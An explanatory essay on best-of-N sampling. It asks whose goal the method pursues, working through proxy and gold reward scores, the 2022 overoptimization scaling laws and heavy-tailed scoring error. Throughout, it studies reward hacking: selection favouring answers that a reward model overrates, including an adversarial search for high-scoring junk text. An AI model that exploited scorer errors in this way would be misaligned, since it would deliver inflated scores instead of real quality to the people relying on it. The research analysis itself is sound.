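# Whose goal does best-of-N sampling pursue? The evidence from proxy and gold reward curves

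## Best-of-N, its two scores and the question of whose goal it serves

Best-of-N sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimise a measurable objective and says it can compete with more elaborate training. With WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, and people significantly preferred even the best of four to a single answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments, says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

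Best-of-N can also fail in a well-known way. In some experiments, as N grows, the winning answer's rating keeps climbing while its real quality rises, peaks and then drops. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on preventing the drop, reports this rise and fall as a common trend. Past the peak, best-of-N still produces one kind of answer more and more reliably, but not the kind its designers wanted. This raises the question of what goal best-of-N itself pursues, and whether it pursues one at all.

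### Sample, score, take the maximum

In best-of-N sampling, a language model (the generator) writes candidate answers, a scorer rates them, and a selection rule picks one. Together these three parts form the composite, and the question is whose goal the composite pursues.

A single run goes as follows. Given a prompt x, the generator draws N answers, each independently of the others. The scorer attaches a number r(x, y) to each answer y. The selection rule then outputs

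$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y),$$

which is to say, whichever of the N answers has the highest number. In one of Lambert's worked examples the scorer rates four answers to a prompt at 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first answer wins. For the next prompt the ratings are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the second wins. Answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt.

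Best-of-N changes the mix of answers that reach the user but leaves the generator unchanged. If N is large, an answer that the generator writes once in a hundred tries can become the usual output, provided the scorer ranks it highest. But best-of-N can't return an answer that the generator never writes, however highly the scorer would have rated it. Some writers call the method rejection sampling, though Lambert keeps that name for a training technique that begins the same way and then fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers.

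### The proxy score

Anything that turns an answer into a number can serve as a scorer, including a set of software tests or a word count. Most experiments on best-of-N use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a human would prefer.

The training data are pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his book, gives a typical one. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, the other says that it is basically just physics, and the annotator picks the first. To get from such choices to a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

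$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, the chance that the judge picks A is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.31 for a pair where the network scores the chosen answer one point higher and 1.31 where it scores it one point lower, so training adjusts the network most on the pairs it gets wrong.

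Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an influential reward model from a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts. They added a final layer that outputs a single number and trained the model on human choices between summaries. Their released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of humans (84.1%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When the edits made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans.

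The proxy score is the number that such a model gives an answer, and the composite selects answers by this number. Only differences between proxy scores carry information, because adding ten points to every score would not change the choices the formula predicts. The zero point is therefore a convention, and anyone comparing reward models has to fix it first.

### The gold score, and why there has to be one

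The proxy score cannot show whether best-of-N is working, because the score rises with N even if quality does not. The highest of a hundred ratings is on average at least as high as the highest of ten. An experimenter therefore needs a second rating that was not used in the selection, called the gold score, which is the rating by the standard that the proxy was built to imitate.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how it will perform in best-of-N, because those pairs are mostly ordinary answers and best-of-N tends to pick unusual ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the region where its errors are large. They add that a larger N may make answers in that region easier to find.

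The obvious gold standard is human judgment, which Stiennon and colleagues used. They used reinforcement learning to optimise against an early version of their reward model to varying degrees, then had annotators judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, to the point where the reward model's ratings ran opposite to the annotators' preferences. Such measurements need many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large fixed reward model in place of human judges and measured both scores up to N = 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did much the same with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of at most 4 billion parameters.

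Treating the gold score as the designer's intent is an idealisation. Gao and colleagues point to a further mismatch, which their setup does not capture, between the labels that count as ground truth and what people actually want. For instance, annotators may pick an answer that only looks like what they wanted. The idealisation is still useful, because without it there would be nothing to measure the proxy against.

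Once both scores are on the same scale, an answer's error is its proxy score minus its gold score. A positive error means that the scorer overrates the answer. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats this error as worth tracking in its own right and calls it "rent", by analogy with income that a firm collects without producing anything. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the gold score would, so selecting by it cannot lower quality as N grows. Quality can fall only when the error varies between answers.

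The baseline is the average gold score of one unselected answer (N = 1). Overoptimization is the range of N in which increasing N raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score.

### Four candidate answers

No part of the composite plans the drift towards high ratings. The generator may do something like planning within a single answer, but it writes each candidate without regard to the other candidates or their ratings. The scorer rates one answer at a time and does not influence what the generator writes next, and the selection rule only compares the ratings. Yet as N grows, the selected outputs shift consistently towards higher ratings, sometimes onto answers that the scorer misjudges. Wahi observes that no part of the process needs to represent the scorer's weakness for this to happen, because keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on those answers.

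There are four candidates for what the composite pursues.

- The designer's intent (gold). People built the scorer to stand for quality, and over some range of N more selection does bring more quality. On this view the later decline is a failure to reach the goal and no evidence of a different one.
- The scorer's rating (proxy). This is the number that the selection rule maximises, and it is the only one of the four that the rule takes as input.
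- The scorer's errors (proxy minus gold). At large N the winners can be the answers that the scorer overrates most, and somebody who saw only those winners might conclude that the composite was hunting for flaws.
- No goal beyond the generator's habits. Every output is something that the generator would have written now and then anyway. Selection is a filter, and perhaps a filter no more has a goal than a sieve does.

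The middle two can differ when answers vary in quality, though they are easy to confuse because a large overrating is one way to get a high rating. Wahi notes that maximising the proxy does not in general maximise the gap between proxy and gold, since gold varies too. Suppose one answer has a gold score of 1 and a proxy score of 1, and another has a gold score of −2 and a proxy score of 0. The scorer is right about the first answer and overrates the second by two points. Best-of-N outputs the first because its proxy score is higher.

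Choosing among the four requires a definition of a goal that applies to something without beliefs or desires. The effective goal of the composite is the quantity that best predicts which answer comes out, and that would change the answer if it were altered. Each half of this definition resembles a more formal idea in the literature. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) grades a system by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

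The definition needs both halves because prediction alone cannot separate quantities that move together. If the scorer happened to rate longer answers higher in every pool anyone had looked at, length would predict the winner as well as the rating does. We could find out which of the two determines the winner by changing the scorer to ignore length and seeing which answer wins.

### An invented example

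A small example with made-up numbers shows how the four candidates differ. The generator writes mostly ordinary answers, some good ones and a few exploits. The exploits might be long, confident, immaculately formatted answers that are wrong but that the scorer rates very highly.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Gold | Proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
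| Exploit | 0.01 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

By the usual standards, this is an excellent scorer. Its score is exactly right for 99% of the generator's answers. Given two random answers of different kinds, it ranks them in the same order as the gold score 94% of the time.

The scorer ranks exploits first, good answers second and ordinary ones last, so the output depends only on which kinds are in the pool. An ordinary answer comes out only if all N candidates are ordinary, which has probability 0.80^N. An exploit comes out if the pool contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.99^N − 0.80^N, the output is a good answer. Weighting each kind by its scores gives the two curves:

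$$\text{expected gold} = 2(0.99^N) - 0.80^N - 1$$

$$\text{expected proxy} = 2 - 0.99^N - 0.80^N$$

| N | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected gold | Expected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 9% | 81% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | −0.27 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 | 2.00 |

Expected gold climbs from a baseline of 0.18, for a single answer with no selection, to a peak of about 0.70 at N = 11, and every further sample lowers it. From N = 53 onwards it is below the baseline, so the user would do better to take a single answer. The proxy score keeps rising as N grows. The expected error is 3(1 − 0.99^N), three times the chance of an exploit, and grows from 0.03 at N = 1 to almost 3 at N = 1,000.

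The example was designed to produce the hump, by putting the scorer's one mistake on a rare and bad answer. Wahi worked out a similar case with five possible outputs, and true quality again rose, from about 0.31 to 0.68, before falling towards 0.10. When he moved the scorer's largest mistake to the most common output, selection lowered quality from the start.

The generator, scorer and selection rule are the same in every row of the table. Whether the pool holds eleven answers or a thousand, the rule outputs the candidate with the highest proxy score. Only the available candidates differ. About one in ten pools of eleven contains an exploit, while practically every pool of a thousand does. This is why the composite appears to serve the designer's goal fairly well at N = 11 and to exploit the scorer at N = 1,000. For the composite to pursue quality at small N and something else at large N,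 one of its three parts would have to contain a switch between those goals, and none does.

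## The 2022 experiment that measured both scores up to 60,000 samples

Researchers had often seen the same rise and fall with real reward models, but nobody had measured it carefully until Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model. This made labels cheap, so they could fit a formula to the gold curve and measure how it changed with the proxy model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

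### A reward model in place of the judges

The gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The experiment defined its score as the ground truth. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-family model fine-tuned on human-written demonstration answers. The prompts were instructions covering a wide range of language tasks.

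The proxies learned from the gold model the way an ordinary reward model learns from people. For each prompt, the generator produced two answers, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer was recorded as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for checking, and trained the proxies on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while the gold model had 6 billion. The researchers dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

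The labels were less noisy than human labels would be. Human judges disagree about close calls, but in this dataset the answer with the higher gold score always won. (Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing the labels at random, and got noisier results.) If the gold model scores answer A 0.1 above answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula says that a judge should pick A about 52% of the time, but here A wins every time. A proxy trained on such data can therefore rank answers well and still get the size of the gaps between their scores wrong.

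The raw proxy and gold scores needed two adjustments before one could be subtracted from the other. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the generator's answers averaged zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation and rescaled each proxy's scores so that the implied probabilities fitted the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out pairs. Neither step changes how a scorer ranks answers, so the same answer still wins, and the adjustments matter only for reading the error off the graph.

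### Every N from one pool

The direct way to find the gold score of best-of-60,000 is to draw 60,000 answers to a prompt, look up the gold score of the winner, and repeat. This is very wasteful because each run yields only one number, and the answers drawn for one value of N aren't reused for the others. Gao and colleagues used a more efficient method described in *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on the browsing model.

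Draw one pool of M answers and sort them by proxy score from worst to best. Now consider every possible group of N answers from the pool. The answer at rank i wins a group exactly when the other N − 1 members all rank below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ such groups. The average gold score of the winners is therefore

$$\sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; g_i,$$

where g_i is the gold score of the answer at rank i. On average this gives the right value for best-of-N, and the same sorted pool serves for every N up to M.

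For example, suppose a pool has four answers whose gold scores, in order of rising proxy score, are 0, 2, 3 and 2. With N = 1, the average gold score is 1.75. With N = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer is selected from three of them, the second from two and the third from one, so the average rises to 2.33. It then falls to 2.25 with N = 3 and to 2 with N = 4, where the top-ranked answer is always selected.

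The estimate is noisiest when N is largest. When N equals the size of the pool, there is only one group, so a single winner determines the value for that prompt. The best-of-N curve is smooth there only if the experimenter averages over enough prompts.

### From number of samples to distance

Gao and colleagues plot the scores against KL divergence rather than N itself. KL divergence measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N, it has a simple formula.

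Give each answer a percentile u according to its proxy score, so that an answer with u = 0.99 beats 99% of what the generator writes. Without selection, every percentile is equally likely. For an answer at percentile u to win, the other N − 1 must all fall below it, so after selection the density at u is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

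$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

OpenAI gives a rough explanation. If a sampler keeps drawing until an answer lands in a set with probability p, the KL divergence from the original distribution is −log p. Best-of-N is roughly like drawing from the top 1/N of the distribution, which suggests a KL divergence of about log N. The exact figure is lower by at most one nat.

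The formula for KL divergence doesn't include the scorer, so best-of-100 moves the output by 3.6 nats whether the scorer is excellent or assigns its ratings at random. The experiment still needs two scores on the vertical axis because KL divergence measures how strongly the composite selects but doesn't measure what it selects for.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence. For a generator that can write only two answers, each half of the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large N becomes. Exact repeats should be rare unless answers are very short, and the horizontal axis in these plots is only a relabelling of N anyway.

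KL grows slowly with N. For large N it is about log N − 1, so ten times as many samples add only 2.3 nats, and N = 60,000 gives about 10 nats. OpenAI says that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning has typically reached about 10 nats before true quality starts to fall. But the two methods can't be compared by KL alone, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

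### The formula for the gold curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that for best-of-N the average gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Here R(0) = 0 because of the recentring. The constant α sets how quickly the first samples raise quality, and β sets how strongly further selection pulls it back.

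The curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d_{\text{peak}}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(The caption to one of the paper's plots gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but by the formula that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.) The gold score is back at the baseline when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. This is twice as far out as the peak in d and four times as far in KL. In samples the distance is enormous, because for large N the conversion from d back to N is roughly

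$$N \approx e^{\,1+d^2}.$$

For an invented scorer with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to baseline at d = 4.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

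Going from one sample to two increases d as much as going from 147 samples to 1,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and the decline is very gradual as the number of samples grows.

This scorer is overoptimized from N = 147 onwards. At N = 60,000 the composite has lost a third of its peak gain, but its answers are still much better than the generator's unselected ones. They are about as good as those of best-of-4 and slightly worse than those of best-of-5. A user would have to draw about 24 million answers per prompt before the selected answers were no better than unselected ones.

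Falling from the peak and doing worse than no selection support different conclusions about the composite's goal. A system that selected against quality would fall below the baseline, while one that selects for something loosely tied to quality can decline from its peak and still stay above the baseline over any range that anyone is likely to test. The exploit example in the previous section did fall below the baseline, at N = 53, but only because its exploits were worse than the average answer and its scorer ranked them above everything else.

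### The test at 60,000, and which scorers turn down

Fitting a two-parameter curve to existing data proves little. Gao and colleagues chose their formula when they had best-of-N results only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and compared the new results with curves whose constants they had fitted to the earlier results alone. They call this a true advance prediction, and for best-of-N it was one. Their formula for reinforcement learning, which has a logarithm in place of the second d, was tested less strictly, because they chose it after seeing all the data.

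The prediction looks more impressive measured in samples than in d, the variable the formula uses. The upper limit rose sixtyfold in samples but only 30% in d, from 2.43 to 3.16. I would trust the formula to describe the curves up to 60,000 samples and be wary of it at 24 million. It can't hold forever, because it has the gold score falling without limit. Given enough samples, the real composite settles on the answer that the scorer rates highest among those the generator can write, and that answer has a fixed gold score.

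The paper plots the curves for the different proxies but does not state the N at which the gold score starts to fall for each proxy size. Its caption describes gold scores as generally increasing at first and later decreasing. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert describes the best-of-N gold curves as flattening and falling while the proxy score keeps climbing, and adds that the gold curves turn over later and more gently with larger proxies. By his description, gold scores within the tested range decline most clearly with small proxies and come closer to levelling off with large ones. Neither source reports that any of the averaged best-of-N curves ends below the baseline.

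The formula shows how one law can produce all of these outcomes. Keep α at 1 and change only β:

| β | Peak at N of about | Gold at peak | Gold at N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.84 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 0.125 | 24 million | 2.0 | 1.91 |

These values are again invented. An experimenter who stopped at 60,000 samples would conclude that the first scorer had become harmful, the second had passed its peak, and the third was still improving slowly. So a gold curve that only flattens within the tested range does not show that its scorer is immune to overoptimization, because the curve may peak at a larger number of samples than anyone has tested.

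Because the gold score returns to baseline at four times the KL of its peak, a gold curve that follows the formula can drop below the baseline by N = 60,000 only if it peaked at 2.5 nats or less, which corresponds to N of about 32 or less. If the curve peaked later, selection still gave a higher gold score than no selection when the experiment ended.

### Larger scorers and more data

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while holding the generator and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew, which they interpret as a steady gain in robustness because they attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The smooth trends let them predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. A designer could in principle use such trends to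 decide when to stop sampling, but would first need gold scores to fit them to.

Training the proxies on more comparisons brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow such clean trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Above that number they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. However, larger proxies did not seem to need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues were cautious about this last result because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

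The experiment also tested whether the small datasets failed because training was too short. A scorer that guesses has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) on held-out pairs. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655. New examples improved the proxies, while repeating old ones helped very little. The gold scores after selection showed the same pattern.

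If held-out loss predicted how well a proxy holds up under selection, a designer could tell a robust scorer from a fragile one before using it. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same held-out loss would hold up equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. They compared held-out loss with the gold score at N = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. The finding is compatible with the warning that average accuracy is a poor guide to the rare answers that best-of-N picks out, because all of these proxies had the same architecture, teacher and source of comparisons. Within such a family, a scorer that is better on ordinary answers may well be better on unusual ones. The result gives much less reason to expect the same across scorers built in different ways.

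Aouad and colleagues have since proposed another formula for the combined effect of data and selection. In it, performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller, so the curve levels off instead of falling as the 2022 curve does.

### No formula for the proxy curve

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though the composite selects by it directly and it can only go up. On the graph, the proxy score looks like a straight line in d, but it bends slightly downwards, so a straight line fitted badly. The parabola that worked for gold gave a much smaller β when they fitted it to proxy scores, and its predictions were too low at high KL, where the proxy score seemed to grow in proportion to d again. Some of the smallest scorers, and some of those with the least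 data, did not follow the trend at all.

The proxy score rises steadily, but the lack of a formula for its curve limits any prediction of the winning answer's average error. That error is the gap between the proxy and gold curves, so a formula for the gold curve alone is not enough to calculate it. For now, experimenters have to measure how much a scorer overrates its winning answers at a given large N.

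### The limits of a gold model

Averaged curves don't show what happens on a single prompt. Gao and colleagues print one example in full, which uses the 1.2-billion-parameter generator and a 12-million-parameter proxy. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Winning answer, in short | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
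| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score rises, falls and rises again. At N = 10 the composite selects the right answer, but by N = 30 it has switched to a worse one with a higher proxy score. Later, the bore hole beats the tornado by less than 0.004 proxy points, and the gold score rises by 0.61. If the two columns are on the same scale, the tornado was overrated by 1.23 points and the pothole by only 0.40, so over that range more selection led to smaller errors. This is only one prompt, and the paper warns that individual questions do not follow the clean average trend. There is little other evidence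 of this kind, since Gao and colleagues said in a forum discussion that they had done little qualitative analysis of the answers.

Gao and colleagues distinguished three gaps between what a composite delivers and what people want. A reward model is less reliable on answers unlike its training data, and it fits even that data imperfectly. The third gap is the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The experiment can't measure this mismatch because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. They thought the mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

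The experiment probably understates the problem even for the two gaps it does cover. The version of the paper published in 2023 adds a warning that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate is likely to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The paper also notes that reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same kind of answer, selection will favour it and the graph will show an improvement. This casts some doubt on the finding that larger proxies are more robust. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and came from the same family, so it may seem robust partly because it shares the gold model's mistakes.

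*WebGPT* had addressed a similar difficulty by training a second reward model on a separate part of the human data and using it to check answers that the first had selected. The second model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64. The researchers expected it to score answers too highly at larger N, since selection against one model would eventually exploit the other as well.

Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT setting, but every result in the paper comes from the InstructGPT prompts. They leave testing other tasks and checking the synthetic method to future work.

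The riddle is a small example of what a gold model can miss. The gold model gave the usual answer, a sponge, 0.48 and the pothole 0.55. The winning text describes the pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". By the experiment's standard, the composite's best result on this prompt came at N = 30,000.

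## Why picking the top score can first raise and then lower true quality

The 2022 formula describes how the gold score bends over as N grows, but it doesn't explain why the score should bend at all. For an explanation, start by writing each answer's proxy score as

$$\text{proxy} = \text{gold} + \text{error}.$$

This only rearranges the definition of error, so it assumes nothing about the scorer. The assumptions are about how large the error can get and whether it is related to the gold score.

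Best-of-N selects only on the proxy score, so a winner that scored 3 is a random draw from the generator's answers that score 3, and its expected gold score is the average gold score of those answers. More samples can therefore lower the expected gold score only if, over some range of proxy scores, higher-scoring answers have lower gold scores on average than lower-scoring ones. Whether such a range exists depends on the error in the proxy score.

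### Normal error that is unrelated to quality

Suppose that gold and error are independent, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. Then the average gold score of answers with proxy score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy}=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\; u.$$

Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix, along with an approximate version for errors that never stray far from their average. Gold and error share the gain in proxy score in proportion to their variances. If both variances are 1, each gets half:

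| N | Winner's proxy | Winner's gold | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the gain in proxy score is scoring error, and the scorer overrates the winner twice as much at N = 1,000 as at N = 10. The gold score still keeps rising as N grows. Any noisy scorer produces a widening gap between the proxy and gold curves, so the gap isn't evidence that the gold score will eventually fall.

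This holds even for a much worse scorer. If the variance of the error is three times that of gold, only a quarter of the gain in proxy score is gold. At N = 1,000, the winner has a proxy score of 6.48, of which 4.86 is error and 1.62 is gold. That gold score is half the 3.24 that a perfect scorer would have found. In general, this fraction equals the correlation between the proxy and gold scores, which is 0.5 here and 0.71 when the variances are equal.

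This holds even if the gold score doesn't follow a bell curve. If a good answer and a bad one get the same high rating, the bad one needed a larger error. With normal error, that extra amount becomes less likely as the rating goes up, so a higher rating is always stronger evidence of quality. The same reasoning works for any independent error whose density is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upwards), such as uniform or exponential error.

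If independent normal noise were a scorer's only flaw, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved.

### Error with a heavy tail

The tail of a normal distribution thins out very quickly. *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023), a forum post by Thomas and Kwa, points out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. If gold and error are both normal, a very high proxy score therefore most likely combines fairly high values of each. If both have a variance of 1, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from 3 + 3 than from 0 + 6. The post contrasts this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which thin out much more slowly. For these, 0 + 6 is nearly three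 times more likely than 3 + 3. Very high scores then tend to come from one extreme component and one ordinary one, so true quality depends heavily on which component is extreme.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t>0.$$

Suppose half of the generator's answers are good, with a gold score of 1, and half are bad, with a gold score of −1. Suppose also that the error is independent of quality and follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

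| Proxy | Error if good | Error if bad | Share that are good | Average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 99 | 101 | 52% | 0.04 |

A rating of 2 means an error of 1 if the answer is good and 3 if it is bad. An error of 1 is nine times as likely, so the rating is good evidence of a good answer. A rating of 100 is almost no evidence of quality, because the two possible errors, 99 and 101, are almost equally likely. (With normal error of variance 1, a rating of 10 would already favour a good answer by hundreds of millions to one.) Ratings above 10 occur about once in a thousand answers and ratings above 100 about once in a million, so the top rating is more likely to be this extreme when N is large. As N grows, the expected gold score therefore rises from its baseline of 0, peaks, and drifts back towards 0.

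Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this return to baseline is general. They keep only the answers whose proxy score is at least t and let t grow. Their theorem needs gold and error to be independent, and three further conditions:

- The gold score has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as one error alone, because a large sum nearly always comes from one large error.
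- The tail of gold is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · Pr(gold > t) / Pr(error > t) goes to zero.

Then the average gold score of the surviving answers goes back to the average over all answers:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid \text{proxy}\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[\text{gold}].$$

By a companion theorem for light-tailed error, the average gold score of the survivors grows without limit if the error is independent of gold, Pr(error > t + 1) / Pr(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, and gold has a finite average but no upper bound.

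Both theorems carry over to best-of-N because it amounts to selection by a threshold. Given the second-highest proxy score in the pool, the winner is a random draw from all possible answers that score above it. That second-highest score is the threshold, and it rises with N.

The result depends on whether gold or the error has the heavier tail. If gold does, the two swap places in the theorem, and almost all of the selection goes toward higher gold reward, even if the error is also heavy-tailed.

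A commenter on the forum post objected to the word "catastrophic", pointing out that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that a company might even take the theorem as reassurance that optimisation does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that a model no better aligned than before its alignment training would be a bad outcome for the company that trained it. The commenter's point is the useful one for best-of-N, because selection with heavy-tailed error stops helping but doesn't do worse than taking a single answer.

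In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a related distinction between a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They also study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimisation proceeds. In the example above, that correlation turns negative among highly rated answers, because those rated 100 are worse on average than those rated 10. Harm in this sense means that true quality falls from its peak, but it can still stay above the baseline throughout.

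The main theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a trained model can gain an enormous average reward while staying close to the original model. It only has to produce answers with rewards above some huge t slightly more often, with a probability of about c/t. The average reward then rises by about c, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Best-of-N can't do this because N fixes how much it changes the probability of each percentile of the scorer's ratings.

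Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real scorers. They could observe only the proxy score, not the error, but they argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since two heavy tails would rarely cancel. They tested two open reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The small model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the chat model's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

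Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score very highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and the chat model would almost certainly never write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by 13 nats, more than best-of-a-million does, and gained about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it could have missed more extreme scores.

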